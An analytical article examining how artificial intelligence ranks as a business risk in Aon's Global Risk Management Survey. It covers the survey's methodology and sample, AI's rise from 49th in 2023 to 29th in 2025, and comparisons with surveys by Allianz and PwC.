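# Artificial Intelligence in Aon's Global Risk Management Survey

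## How Aon's survey ranks business risks

Aon, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, advises organisations on risk and arranges their insurance. Every two years since 2007, it has conducted the Global Risk Management Survey, in which managers choose the risks that matter most to their organisations from a prepared list. Aon uses their answers to rank the risks by how critical respondents consider them now (the current risk ranking) and how critical they expect them to be in three years (the future risk ranking). Artificial intelligence (AI) rose from 49th in the current ranking in 2023 to 29th in 2025. It is eighth in the future ranking for 2028, which appears in Aon's *A New Era of Converging Risks and Accelerating Disruption*.

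Aon openly uses the survey to market its services. Aon (2021) presented that year's edition on its website under the heading "Aon Featured Differentiator", and in a podcast summary Aon (2021) promised to explain "how Aon can help clients address and mitigate" the risks. This does not make the answers false, but Aon earns money when companies act on the results it writes up. In Aon's *Global Risk Management Survey 2019* (2019), for example, respondents ranked political risk 15th. The firm called that too low and predicted a rise because insurers had more political risk cover to offer, which is evidence about the insurance market more than about politics.

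### The questionnaire

Respondents answer online, and since 2021 they have been able to do so in any of 11 languages. Aon gives everyone the same list of named risks within an edition, ranging from cyber attacks to kidnap and ransom, but revises the list between editions. It had 55 entries in 2017, 69 in 2019 and, according to an industry report from Aon (2021), 60 in 2021. Aon's *Global Risk Management Survey 2023* (2023) lists 61, including "Other", which ranked 44th and moved every risk below it down one place, so AI appears at number 50 instead of 49.

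For the current ranking, Aon asked respondents in 2019 to "identify and rank" the key risks facing their organisation. For the future ranking, it asked them to name only the top five risks they expected in three years' time. The 2023 report also separates the two, with a global top ten for the present and a top five for the future.

Further questions concern what has already happened and what the organisation has done about it:

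- whether it suffered a loss from the risk in the 12 months before the survey;
- whether it has a plan or formal review in place for the risk;
- which steps it has taken: assessing the risk, quantifying it (estimating in money what it could cost), writing a risk management plan or a continuity plan, or looking into insurance and other ways to finance a loss.

The question about steps dates from 2019. The question about plans measures what Aon calls risk readiness, the share of respondents who say they have a plan or formal review for a risk. The main 2019 report charts "reported readiness" for ten risks, and the construction-industry volume of Aon's *Global Risk Management Survey 2019* (2019) gives the same ten figures under the words "plan or formal review". Readiness is therefore based on yes-or-no answers about whether a plan or review exists, and does not measure its quality. In 2019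 and 2023 Aon tabulated readiness for the top ten current risks, which did not include AI.

Much of the rest of the questionnaire is about buying insurance, and the answers also serve as market research for Aon, which is a broker. In 2019 Aon asked how companies chose an insurer, whether they had cyber cover and whether they owned a captive, an insurance company that a business sets up to insure itself.

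### Who answers

| Edition | Respondents | Countries and territories | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,843 | 64 | 11 |
| 2019 | 2,672 | 60 | 8 |
| 2021 | 2,344 | 60 | 11 |
| 2023 | 2,842 | 61 | 11 |
| 2025 | 2,941 | 63 | 11 |

Aon collected responses for the 2017 and 2019 editions in the last quarters of 2016 and 2018, and for the 2025 edition between April and June 2025.

Aon's methodology page for the 2025 edition breaks the sample down by job. Risk and insurance managers made up 34 percent, chief finance officers 17 percent, other finance and treasury staff 13 percent, chief executives 9 percent and chief risk officers 7 percent. Chief technology officers and chief information security officers made up only 1 percent each, so the sample included few of the people likely to know a company's AI systems best. The full breakdown adds up to 101 percent because of rounding. The 2023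 edition instead used overlapping "buyer groups", with 73.4 percent of respondents in risk, 33.1 percent in the C-suite (the most senior executives) and 23.2 percent in finance. Those groups add up to 155 percent in total because one person could belong to several. The lower share of risk managers in 2025 is therefore not evidence that their number collapsed.

Respondents' rankings varied with their jobs. Risk managers placed cyber crime second in Aon's *Global Risk Management Survey 2017* (2017), while the whole sample placed it fifth. Chief executives and finance chiefs tended to emphasise risks with direct financial consequences, such as an economic slowdown. Rankings also varied with company size. Businesses with revenue above $1 billion put cyber crime second, while smaller ones put it much lower.

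In the 2025 sample, 68 percent of companies were private and 21 percent were public. About 59 percent reported revenue below $1 billion, 32 percent reported more and the rest declined to disclose it. Industrials and manufacturing was the largest sector at 19 percent, followed by food, agribusiness and beverage (11 percent), construction and real estate (10 percent) and natural resources (9 percent). Technology, media and communications made up 4 percent, down from 7 percent in 2023, so a larger share of technology companies cannot explain AI's rise between those two editions.

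The regional mix has shifted more. Europe's share of respondents fell from 48 percent in 2019 to 39 percent in 2025, while Latin America's rose from 11 to 23 percent. Italy's share fell from almost 16 percent in 2019 to 3 percent in 2023. Such shifts can change a risk's global rank even if nobody's opinion changes, because regions rank risks differently. In 2019, North American respondents ranked cyber attacks first, while Latin American respondents left them out of their top ten. Aon does not mention any weighting to correct for this.

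Cash flow risk rose from 12th in 2017 to eighth in 2019, which Aon attributed largely to the many small and medium-sized companies that took part. Companies with revenue under $1 billion made up 63 percent of the 2019 sample, but they had already made up 61 percent in 2017. An increase of two percentage points seems too small to explain a rise of four places.

Judging by Aon's wording, its own clients are probably a large part of the survey's sample and may be most of it, but no edition gives a figure. Insurance Journal's *Brand Damage, Financial Head Aon’s Survey of Top 10 Global Risks* (2015) quotes Aon explaining that year's top result by what its "global clients strongly felt". The 2019 report gives a percentage for the largest firms in the sample and in the next sentence calls them "these clients". In 2021 Aon wrote of the "client concerns" that the survey highlights, and the 2023 report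 directs readers with questions to "your Aon representative". To the extent that respondents are clients, the results describe companies that already buy insurance and advice, which are likely to think about risk more formally than businesses at large.

### From answers to ranks

The methodology notes for 2019, 2023 and 2025 are a few sentences long. Aon states that its own analytics centre tabulated the responses, that percentages may not add up to 100 and that revenue is in US dollars. The notes do not explain how Aon found and invited respondents or how many declined. They also do not explain how Aon combined thousands of individual answers into one ranking, including whether a first place counted for more than a tenth or every mention counted the same.

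The 2019 construction volume ranks all 69 risks among roughly 190 construction respondents, except for blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which have no rank. Probably none of those respondents chose either one, which would mean that people pick a limited number of risks rather than ranking the whole list. Two risks tie for tenth place in the 2023 Asia Pacific results, as one would expect if the ranking comes from adding up votes or points.

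If that is right, the lower ranks depend on few responses. In 2019 the 2,672 respondents could name five future risks each, or 13,360 choices at most. Spread evenly over 69 risks, that would be fewer than 200 each, and in practice the choices are concentrated on a few risks. A handful of people could therefore move a risk near the bottom of the list several places.

Aon publishes each risk's rank but not the underlying scores, so the gap between eighth and ninth place could be one vote or several hundred. A risk can also fall in the ranking while concern about it grows, if concern about other risks grows faster.

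A risk's rank does not measure its probability or expected loss (the chance of an event multiplied by its cost). In the results Aon published in 2023, cyber attacks ranked first, and 18.3 percent of respondents reported a loss from them. Commodity prices and scarcity of materials ranked seventh, but 64 percent reported a loss. Damage to reputation ranked eighth, and 8 percent reported a loss. The ranking therefore does not show how often each risk causes losses. These percentages count companies, not money, so a rare but ruinous event could still deserve a high rank.

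Pandemics are the clearest case of ranks following attention. Respondents ranked them 60th of 69 risks in late 2018, one place below AI. They rose to seventh in 2021, after Covid-19, and fell to 32nd by 2023. Aon accepts that attention follows the news. In both 2017 and 2019, it compared the top risks with the previous year's headlines and pointed out how well they matched.

Changes in wording can also affect a risk's rank. In 2019, "accelerated rates of change in market factors" rose from 38th to third, the largest jump Aon had recorded up to then. The 2017 entry had also included the "geopolitical risk environment", which Aon removed in 2019 when it added a separate entry for geopolitical volatility. Aon attributes the rise to trade wars and Brexit, which surely explain much of it, but respondents were also judging a slightly different item.

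The future ranking is hard to check because respondents predict risks three years ahead, but the survey appears every two years, so no edition falls on the target year. Comparisons with the nearest editions are mixed. Respondents in 2017 correctly expected economic slowdown to rank first, but they also expected business interruption to fall to 21st by 2020, and it ranked fourth in the 2019 edition.

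### Technology risks before 2023

A technology risk first reached the top ten in 2011, when "technology failure/system failure" came ninth, but it had dropped out by 2013. Cyber risk entered the top ten in 2015 at number nine, up from 18th in the previous edition, according to Risk & Insurance's *Risk Managers Rank Global Risks* (2015). It was fifth in 2017 and sixth in 2019, and has ranked first since 2021. Rory Moloney, an Aon executive quoted in Aon's *2021's Top 10 Risks* (2021), linked its growth to companies' faster move onto digital systems during the pandemic.

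AI had no entry of its own in 2017, but that year Aon added "disruptive technologies/innovation", a broad category for inventions that upset established markets. Respondents ranked it 20th and expected it to be tenth by 2020. It rose to 14th in 2019, and Aon (2019) reported that half of all industry sectors had it in their top ten. But it was not in the global top ten in 2021, and by 2023 it was 40th. Respondents in 2025 made much the same forecast about AI, and the 2017 forecast is the closest precedent.

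Aon made "Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)" a separate entry in 2019, when it also added blockchain, cryptocurrencies and the "digital economy". AI ranked 59th of 69 risks. Aon also kept "disruptive technologies" on the list and mentioned "AI-driven tools like machine learning" when explaining why that risk had risen. A manager worried about AI could reasonably have chosen either entry, so AI's rank may understate the concern. Both entries appeared again in 2023.

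The published top ten for 2021 shows only that AI was not in it. AI rose from 59th in 2019 to 49th in 2023, mainly because the list became shorter. Ten entries ranked below it in 2019 and eleven in 2023.

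## The 2023 survey placed AI 49th

Aon carried out its ninth survey in June and July 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The 2,842 respondents ranked AI 49th of 60 current risks and 17th in the future ranking for 2026. Aon's *Global Risk Management Survey Key Findings* (2023) called the 32-place difference a "massive" rise. Political risk and climate change, which Aon also singled out as gaining momentum, rose five places each.

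Ranks near the bottom of the list probably depend on few answers, so a jump of 32 places does not necessarily mean that many people expected AI to become critical.

### AI's neighbours on the list

Aon published the full ranking both with and without the entry "Other", which is why AI sometimes appears at 50. The order is the same in both versions, and Aon uses 49 in its commentary.

| Risk | Rank without "Other" | Rank with "Other" |
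|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks/data breach | 1 | 1 |
| Technology or system failure | 14 | 14 |
| Data privacy requirements | 31 | 31 |
| Outdated technology infrastructure | 35 | 35 |
| Disruptive technologies | 40 | 40 |
| Intellectual property | 45 | 46 |
| Theft | 46 | 47 |
| Globalisation/emerging markets | 47 | 48 |
| Fraud or embezzlement | 48 | 49 |
| **Artificial intelligence** | **49** | **50** |
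| Outsourcing | 50 | 51 |
| Terrorism | 51 | 52 |
| Blockchain | 57 | 58 |

Fraud ranked just above AI, and outsourcing just below it. A rank in the forties means that respondents saw more pressing dangers elsewhere, not that they saw no danger in AI, since few managers would call fraud or theft harmless.

Several risks ranked above AI overlap with it. An employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot creates a data privacy problem, and a company whose AI product copies protected work has an intellectual property problem. Respondents ranked extortion 59th, second from last, although ransomware is a form of extortion. Aon discusses ransomware under cyber risk, which ranked first, and most respondents presumably counted it there too. The published ranks don't show how many respondents also counted AI risks under other entries.

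### Who expected AI to matter by 2026

Aon's *Key Findings* (2023), the web version of the report, lists "six industries" that put AI among their top ten future risks: "professional services, financial institutions, insurance, technology, media and communications, and the public sector". Fortune repeated the number. But Aon's industry table treats "Technology, Media and Communications" as a single category, so the list contains only five. Most likely, someone at Aon counted technology separately from media and communications, although a sixth industry could have been left out of the sentence.

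The five sectors on Aon's list made up about 25 percent of the sample. The list does not include the three largest sectors, manufacturing, food and construction, which together made up 39 percent.

Professional services firms, such as accountants and consultants, ranked AI fourth among their future risks. Aon's *Top Risks Facing Professional Service Firms* (2023) explained that many of them had already adopted AI. Aon expected the technology to change the severity of their existing risks, including professional liability (claims from clients over bad work), cyber attacks and intellectual property disputes. It also saw that AI could help firms innovate, which might offset some of this, as failure to innovate ranked fifth on the same list.

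Public sector respondents ranked AI tenth. The concern in Aon's *Top Risks Facing Public Sector Organizations* (2023) is bias. A government might train a system on past decisions about funding eligibility, and the system would then repeat any prejudice in those decisions. These explanations are Aon's, and respondents may have had other reasons. The samples were also small, with about 100 respondents from each of these two sectors.

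The gap between current and future risks is clearest for financial institutions. Aon lists AI among their top ten future risks but not among their current top ten, which it published in *Cyber Attack-Data Breach is Top Business Risk Facing Financial Institutions* (2024). The current list includes interest rates, cash flow and environmental risk.

Answers also differed by job and by country. Human resources staff were the only professional group to put AI in their top ten future risks, ranking it eighth. They were also the only group to include an ageing workforce, so they may have been thinking of AI mainly as a staffing matter. Respondents in the UK ranked AI third, tied with climate change, and those in India ranked it seventh. The UK ranking is based on roughly 230 people and the Indian one on about 40, so the Indian ranking could easily have been different with another sample.

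### Aon's disagreement with its respondents

Aon wrote that climate change, AI and intellectual property "should have been ranked higher by participants", and discussed each under the heading "Underrated Risks".

Aon found 49th place "surprising" given the Hollywood writers' strike, in which AI was an issue, and the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, the researcher known as the "godfather of AI". But headlines are weak evidence of what a particular company stands to lose, and Aon's surveys have tended to follow them too closely, as they did with pandemics.

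Aon reports that 95 percent of business leaders in a 2023 survey said AI would probably "unleash a new wave of economic value", and that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy. These expected benefits suggest that companies will adopt AI quickly, which matters for risk, but the figures do not measure how much harm it would do.

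In the rest of its argument, Aon described harms without giving figures. It expected AI to increase exposure to cyber attacks, cause legal problems and worsen skills shortages. It pointed to the lack of "guardrails" and wrote that AI would introduce new risks while "changing the severity and velocity of many existing risks". It gave healthcare as an example, calling the dangers there "readily apparent", but did not list healthcare among the sectors with AI in their future top ten risks.

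Aon's best point is about existing risks, but it does not clearly support a higher rank for AI. If AI makes cyber attacks worse, a manager can reasonably rank cyber attacks first, as respondents did. Aon would need to show that managers had overlooked AI's effect on the other entries as well, and it cannot show that from the ranks.

Aon also wrote that the risk was growing so fast that AI would "likely have major implications well in advance of our next survey". This forecast is more specific than saying AI deserved a higher rank, and readers can check it when the next survey comes out.

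Aon was less consistent about why respondents had ranked AI so low. In the key findings, it suggested that "perhaps" many organisations were taking a "wait-and-see approach", aware of the possible risks but unsure how they would use the technology. The press release, *Failure to Attract and Retain Talent Reaches Highest Ever Ranking* (2023), instead said the ranks of AI and climate change suggested "a lack of awareness". These explanations conflict unless they refer to different groups of respondents, which Aon did not say. The press release also omits AI's 17th place in the future ranking, the result that fits least well with its explanation.

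In a podcast about the results, Joe Peiser, who ran Aon's commercial risk business, came closer to the first reading. He took the move from 49th to 17th as a sign that organisations recognised AI's "cybersecurity, legal, operational, and human capital risks" as well as its economic potential (Aon, 2023).

The passage on AI ends by recommending that risk managers understand AI's "liabilities and insurance implications", a subject on which Aon sells advice. A broker has more reason to tell clients that they underrate a risk than that they overrate it.

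### Karim Lakhani's criticism

Karim Lakhani, a Harvard Business School professor who studies AI in business, also criticized the ranking. *AI was not even in the top 20 business risks* (Jones, 2023), a Fortune article published the day after Aon's announcement, quoted him calling the ranking "shocking" and saying, "For me, it's top five or top three."

Lakhani meant something broader by AI risk than Aon did, including both using AI badly and "not doing enough in the space." A company that adopts AI too slowly may lose customers to faster rivals, but Aon's list already covered that risk under failure to innovate, which respondents ranked ninth, and increasing competition, which they ranked tenth. Some of what Lakhani wanted in the top five was therefore already in the top ten under other names, though it is unknown how much of it respondents connected with AI.

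He attributed the low rank to fatigue. Executives had heard in quick succession about blockchain, web3, cryptocurrency, the metaverse, and augmented and virtual reality, and several of these had disappointed. Leaders who had watched promised technologies spread slowly might treat AI as a problem for later. He also thought that many chief executives had not done the work of understanding AI, and that they could not hand this work to outsiders as they had with earlier technology.

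The survey results fit Lakhani's explanation. Blockchain was 57th in 2023, and respondents ranked AI much higher for 2026 than for the present. But people who had thought carefully about AI and concluded that it would matter later would have given the same answers. Aon's published results contain nothing on fatigue, so the explanation remains a plausible guess by someone who knows the field.

He compared AI with cyber risk, which he said companies had ignored "for the longest time" before boards took it seriously. Cyber risk did climb to the top of Aon's rankings, but "disruptive technologies" fell, so low-ranked technology risks do not always rise.

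### The case for the respondents

Aon asked managers about current risks to their own organisations, not about AI's importance to the economy or its danger to society. A low rank could therefore be accurate for a food producer or a builder that used little or no AI in mid-2023. Jones also wrote that many sectors may not have had enough exposure to AI to consider it a serious threat.

The differences between sectors give this reading some support. Aon described the industries that ranked AI among their top ten future risks as ones that had "invested in and investigated" the technology, so concern was higher in industries with more exposure to AI. The support is limited because Aon published no figures on how much AI each sector used.

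Another survey from the same months suggests that the wording of the question made a large difference. PwC's *Reinsurance Banana Skins Survey 2023* (2023) reports on a poll of 589 people in and around the insurance industry, conducted between May and August 2023. AI entered its ranking at seventh for insurance as a whole and sixth for reinsurance (insurance for insurers), though only 41 respondents came from reinsurance. PwC's *Insurance Banana Skins 2023* (2023) explains that the poll was about risks to the whole sector over the next two to three years. The closest match in Aon's survey is the future ranking by insurers, which broadly agrees with PwC's results and also has AI in the top ten.

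Allianz's customers, brokers and other respondents also ranked technology low. In the insurer's *Risk Barometer 2023* (2023), published that January, "new technologies" fell from 12th to 14th. Only 6 percent of respondents chose it, down from 9 percent, even though the entry covered electric vehicles, nanotechnology and 5G as well as AI. This is weaker evidence than the insurance poll because the survey came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before most companies had had time to react.

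Managers may also have seen AI mainly as an opportunity. In PwC's *Cyber and digital technology risks are a key concern for businesses* (2023), a survey of more than 3,900 business and risk leaders, 60 percent saw generative AI that way. Someone who expects a technology to help the company has a reason to leave it off a short list of threats. The finding suggests that leaders had noticed AI, but it doesn't show whether they understood its risks.

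Keith Tracey, a managing director at Aon, offered an explanation that applies to surveys in general. They "focus on the past and thereby often miss the next big one", wrote Tracey (2024) in *Understanding Risk*, a summary of the results for professional services firms. His example was the absence of pandemics from many top-ten lists before 2020. If he is right, respondents could have known about AI and still ranked it low because it had not yet caused them any losses. Their answers would then reflect their experience accurately but be a poor guide to future risks.

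On the published evidence, the press release's "lack of awareness" is the least convincing explanation for the sample as a whole, because the same respondents placed AI 17th for 2026 in the same questionnaire. However, the rank combines all their answers, so a well-informed minority could have lifted AI to 17th while most respondents gave it no thought.

### Telling unawareness from judgement

Aon could check part of this from its existing responses by counting how many respondents left AI out of both their current and future risks. A large number would be consistent with widespread unawareness. If many respondents instead listed AI only as a future risk, they had evidently considered it and decided that it could wait.

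Aon also asks whether an organisation has assessed a risk, but it published those answers only for the top ten. The same figures for AI would be more informative than its rank, because they would indicate whether companies had examined their use of AI or were guessing, even if they guessed correctly.

Researchers would also need to find out what AI each company was using, including chatbots that employees had adopted without permission, and compare this with what the manager who filled in the questionnaire believed. If companies that used AI heavily ranked it much higher than companies that used none, the low overall rank would mostly reflect low use. If managers at the heavy users ranked it just as low and were unaware of that use, Aon's press release would have been right about them.

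Later losses would help to test whether AI belonged in 49th place. It would have deserved a higher rank if, in the months after the survey, it had cost companies more than the risks ranked in the thirties and forties did. That comparison is difficult because companies may record a loss involving AI as a cyber attack or a lawsuit, which obscures AI's part in it.

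## The 2025 survey placed AI 29th, and eighth by 2028

When Aon repeated the survey between April and June 2025, AI rose 20 places to 29th of 60 risks in the current ranking, which reflects how critical respondents considered each risk to their organisations. In the future ranking, which now reflected how critical they expected each risk to be in 2028, AI rose from 17th to eighth.

Aon's publicity led with AI's projected rank of eighth. The key findings open with two top-ten tables, and AI appears only in the one for 2028. Its current rank, 29th, is in an appendix to the country reports. The key findings give the current ranks of other risks outside the top ten, including climate change (16th), theft (48th) and harassment (53rd), but not of AI. In the press release, Aon quoted Richard Waterer, its global risk consulting leader, on "how quickly new forces like AI and climate move to the forefront"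 of the future rankings.

The two rankings are easy to confuse. The Bermudian newspaper *The Royal Gazette* correctly reported that AI had entered the top ten future risks, but its headline, *Cyber and AI risks dominate business threats, survey finds*, is about the present. In the current ranking, AI was 29th, one place below counterparty credit risk, the danger that a customer or business partner fails to pay.

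### The rise in the current ranking

Most of AI's rise between 2019 and 2023 came from the list getting shorter. The 2025 list was as long as the 2023 one and used the same name for AI, so neither length nor wording explains the new rise. Several risks that AI overtook stayed roughly where they were. Absenteeism moved from 41st to 39th, rising healthcare costs from 42nd to 45th and theft from 46th to 48th. No risk in the current top ten climbed as far as AI. Among those ten, geopolitical volatility rose the most, from 21st to ninth.

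Geopolitical volatility may still have gained more votes than AI, since ranks in the lower half of the list probably depend on fewer answers.

In 2023 Aon predicted that AI would probably have "major implications" well before the next survey. AI's rise to 29th supports this only weakly, because that is still a modest rank for a risk with major implications. AI was also not among the ten risks from which respondents most often reported losses in the previous 12 months.

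### Regions, countries and sectors

North American respondents ranked AI third among their future risks in Aon's *Rethinking Resilience* (2025). Respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) ranked it eighth in Aon's *Turning Uncertainty into Opportunity* (2025), and those in Asia Pacific ranked it ninth in a regional report also titled *Rethinking Resilience* (2025). AI was outside the current top ten in all three regions, so the global gap between its current and future rankings appears in each of them.

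Indian respondents ranked AI second among future risks in 2025, up from seventh in 2023, according to The Hans India's *Cyber Threats and Data Privacy Top Risk Agenda for Indian Companies* (2025). AI was not among their current top ten risks. In the UK, AI fell from joint third to joint fifth among future risks. British managers may have been just as worried about AI as before but more worried about other risks. Aon's *Country-Level Findings* (2025) describes geopolitical volatility as "rising fast" there.

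Professional service firms are the clearest exception to the tendency to see AI as a future risk rather than a current one. In Aon (2025), they ranked AI fifth among current risks and second among future ones. In 2023 they had ranked it fourth among future risks. Law firms, which Aon analysed separately, ranked AI fourth among current risks. Unlike professional service firms as a whole, they also had "disruptive technologies" in their current top ten, and that entry may include some of their concern about AI.

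Aon (2026) also ranked the sector's risks by region. AI was fourth among current risks in both EMEA and North America but fifth worldwide. The worldwide rank was lower because economic slowdown ranked above AI in EMEA, damage to reputation ranked above it in North America, and both ranked above it overall. The regional samples were probably small. About 100 professional service respondents took part in 2023, and if the 2025 number was similar, each regional ranking is based on a few dozen people.

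### Whether a different sample explains the rise

The main changes in the 2025 sample suggest that it contained fewer of the people who already worried about AI, so a change in who answered the survey probably doesn't explain AI's climb.

The five sectors that Aon named as most concerned about AI in 2023 made up about 25 percent of respondents that year and 22 percent in 2025. Technology, media and communications accounted for nearly all of the decline. The US share of respondents fell more, from 22.1 to 15.8 percent. North Americans ranked AI well above its global position in the list of future risks, so a smaller US share should have lowered AI's global rank.

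Europeans made up for much of the decline in the American share of respondents. Europe's share was about 34 percent in 2023, based on adding up the percentages in Aon's country table, and 39 percent in 2025. EMEA's future rank for AI was the same as the global one, five places below North America's. Latin America's share has increased greatly since 2019, but this doesn't affect the comparison between 2023 and 2025 because the region already supplied about 24 percent of respondents in 2023, compared with 23 percent in 2025.

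The companies were also similar in size and ownership. In both years, about 32 percent reported revenue above $1 billion, and the share of public companies rose from 20 to 21 percent.

Shifts between these sectors and regions therefore probably do not explain AI's rise, and may have hidden part of it. The regional evidence is weaker for the current ranking than for the future one, because Aon's regional top tens do not show whether Americans also ranked AI unusually high as a current risk.

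A change in respondents' jobs is harder to rule out. In 2023, human resources staff made up 12.4 percent of the sample and were the only professional group with AI in their future top ten. Aon's 2025 breakdown uses different categories, but the risk, finance, technology and top executive posts described earlier account for 82 percent of respondents. Human resources and all other jobs make up the remaining 18 percent or so, which means the share of human resources staff could have risen only slightly.

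The sector figures also don't show what changed within each sector. The banks that answered in 2025 may have used more AI than those that answered in 2023, either because banks in general had adopted it or because Aon reached different banks. Aon could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the answers of companies that took part in both surveys.

### The survey's record as a forecast

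Respondents in 2023 forecast AI's rank for 2026, and the 2025 results allow an early check. Aon printed each future risk's new rank with its change since 2023. AI was eighth in the new forecast for 2028, up nine places, so the earlier forecast for 2026 was 17th.

| Risk | 2023 rank | Rank forecast for 2026 | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 49 | 17 | 29 |
| Geopolitical volatility | 21 | 14 | 9 |
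| Climate change | 17 | 12 | 16 |
| Increasing competition | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Business interruption | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Failure to attract or retain talent | 4 | 4 | 11 |

The 2025 answers came about a year before the forecast date, so AI's 29th place does not yet make the forecast wrong. A steady rise from 49th to 17th over three years would have put AI at about 28th after two, so it was almost exactly on schedule. But the remaining 12 places could be harder to gain than the first 20, because risks further up the list probably have more votes.

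Respondents were right that geopolitical volatility would rise but underestimated how far. Climate change moved only one place towards its forecast rank. Respondents expected business interruption to fall, but it stayed second. Talent, which they had expected to hold its rank, dropped out of the top ten.

A rough test of the forecasts is to compare them with a guess that every risk would keep its 2023 rank. Across the 11 risks with all three figures available, the forecasts missed the 2025 ranks by a total of 39 places, and the guess would have missed by 48. Almost all of that advantage comes from AI. For the other ten risks, the totals are 27 and 28.

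Even this comparison may overstate how accurate the respondents were. Most of the 11 forecasts are available only because the risk was in the future top ten again in 2025. A risk that respondents wrongly expected to become important, and had stopped worrying about two years later, would be missing.

Aon has no 2026 edition, so there will be no direct test of the forecast. Aon's finance chief told Fortune (2026) that cyber had recently overtaken geopolitical risk as the main concern in a yearly poll of "top CEOs". He presumably meant a different poll, since cyber risk has ranked first in the Global Risk Management Survey since 2021.

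### Why Allianz's respondents ranked AI second

AI rose much faster in the insurer Allianz's annual survey of business risks. In January 2025, the *Allianz Risk Barometer 2025* (Allianz Commercial, 2025) ranked it tenth, with 10 percent of respondents choosing it. A year later, the *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (Allianz Commercial, 2026) ranked it second, with 32 percent of 3,338 respondents choosing it. AI had not ranked above tenth in any of the five previous editions (Allianz Commercial, 2026).

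Second place looks hard to reconcile with Aon's 29th, but the surveys differ in almost every respect.

| | Aon, 2025 edition | Allianz, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | April to June 2025 | October and November 2025 |
| Respondents | Managers and executives | Allianz customers, brokers, trade bodies and insurance staff, including Allianz's own |
| Subject | The respondent's own organisation | An industry the respondent knows well |
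| Listed risks | 60 | 20 |
| Time horizon | Now, and in three years | The year ahead |
| Published result | Rank only | Rank and share of respondents choosing each risk |

List length makes a large difference. Twenty-ninth of 60 is about halfway down, equivalent to tenth on a list of 20. Allianz also combines risks that Aon separates, such as business interruption and supply chain failure, which Aon's respondents ranked second and seventh. Fewer entries can therefore rank above AI on Allianz's list.

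The wording of Allianz's question probably also raises AI's rank. An underwriter who answers for the whole food industry may be thinking of the companies that use AI most, while a food producer in Aon's survey answers only for itself. The time horizon matters too, because Allianz asks about the year ahead, which falls between Aon's 2025 and 2028 rankings. Aon's 2028 ranking is close to Allianz's, since eighth of 60 is equivalent to roughly third of 20.

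The scoring is easier to follow in Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026). Respondents choose up to three risks, and the published figure is the percentage who chose each one. These percentages show how secure a rank is. In 2025, AI ranked tenth, only one percentage point ahead of the next two risks. In 2026, it ranked second, three points ahead of business interruption.

Timing must account for part of the difference, because AI rose from tenth to second in Allianz's survey within a year under much the same method, and Aon's survey took place roughly in the middle of that year. If the share of respondents choosing AI rose steadily from 10 to 32 percent, it would have been about 22 percent in May 2025, enough for fourth or fifth place on Allianz's list. On that assumption, timing explains only the difference between second and about fifth place. Fifth of 20 corresponds to 15th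 of 60, so Aon's longer list would explain about ten more places. The question, the horizon and the choice of respondents would explain the rest of the gap to 29th.

But the steady rise is a guess. If most of the increase came after June 2025, AI would still have been near tenth place on Allianz's list when Aon ran its survey, and list length alone could explain the gap. Aon could narrow down the explanations by asking a sample of its respondents Allianz's question in the same month as its own.

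Allianz also renamed the category between its two editions, from "New technologies" in 2025, with AI and connected or autonomous machines as examples, to "Artificial intelligence" in 2026. The clearer label may have attracted some votes, but it is unlikely to have tripled them, since the old one already mentioned AI first and covered more technologies. British respondents had ranked the category fifth under its old name.

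The two surveys also differ on where concern is greatest. North America ranked AI highest as a future risk among the three Aon regions above, but in Allianz's 2026 results AI ranked fourth in the US and first in Australia, Brazil and Colombia. Some of these national results may be unreliable because Allianz publishes a ranking for any country with at least 15 respondents.

Allianz's respondents turned against AI less sharply than its new rank suggests. The share who thought AI brought their industry more risks than benefits rose from 15 to 19 percent, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 50 to 44 percent. Part of that fall may come from a new "don't know yet" option, which a quarter of respondents chose. Allianz's *AI Risk* also reports that confirmed losses from AI remain limited and that, on claims data alone, AI would not yet be among the largest causes of loss.

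## Preparedness, and Aon's link between AI, cyber and reputation

Aon's global results do not show how many companies have prepared for AI. Aon reports readiness (the share of respondents with a plan or formal review for a risk) only for the ten highest current risks, and AI ranked 29th in 2025.

A readiness figure for AI could exist for sectors that ranked it higher. Technology and media companies placed AI seventh among current risks in Aon's *Technology, Media and Communications* (2025), and professional service firms and law firms also had it in their top ten, but none of Aon's reports on these groups gives one. Financial institutions ranked AI second among future risks in Aon's *Adapting to Disruption* (2025), but it was not in their current top ten.

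Aon also publishes 38 country-level reports for 2025. The British report has no readiness figure for AI. Another country's report might have one if AI is among the top ten current risks there, because in 2023 Aon published readiness figures for Asia Pacific's own leading risks.

The closest published figure is that only 15 percent of technology and media leaders were confident that their risk management programmes dealt adequately with AI, which Aon attributes to "our survey". If that means the Global Risk Management Survey, which had about 120 respondents from the sector, 15 percent would be about 18 people. Confidence also differs from readiness, since a manager who has a plan for AI but doubts that it will work would count as ready. Those who understand the technology best may also have the most doubts.

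Other firms have asked directly about AI preparations. In EY's (2026) survey, 62 percent of insurers had a company-wide framework for governing AI, and 55 percent had a formal policy on generative AI. Insurers manage risk for a living, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for the manufacturers and builders in Aon's sample.

The Royal Gazette reported that Aon had warned of businesses "dangerously underprepared" for cyber attacks and AI. The global results cannot support this claim for AI, and nearly nine in ten respondents had a plan or review of some kind for cyber attacks.

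### Readiness and losses for cyber and reputational risk

Cyber and reputational risk are the two top-ten entries that Aon most often connects with AI.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: plan or formal review | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Cyber: loss in the previous 12 months | 18.3% | 13.9% |
| Reputation: plan or formal review | 50.7% | 53.2% |
| Reputation: loss in the previous 12 months | 8.0% | 9.0% |

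The fall in cyber losses is the only large change. The one-point rise in reputational losses could be due to chance, even if all of the nearly 3,000 respondents to each edition answered the question.

Fewer companies reported cyber losses even though Aon describes a growing threat. In the 2025 key findings, Aon wrote that cyber incidents rose "22 percent in 2025", citing its own Cyber Risk Report. But Insurance Journal's *Reputation Risk Can Overshadow Ransom in Cyberattacks, Aon Says* (2025), published that July, dates the same increase to 2024. The earlier date must be right, since a report already out in July could not have covered all of 2025. The Royal Gazette repeated the wrong year and also attributed the rise to generative AI, though Aon had only mentioned AI in the next sentence.

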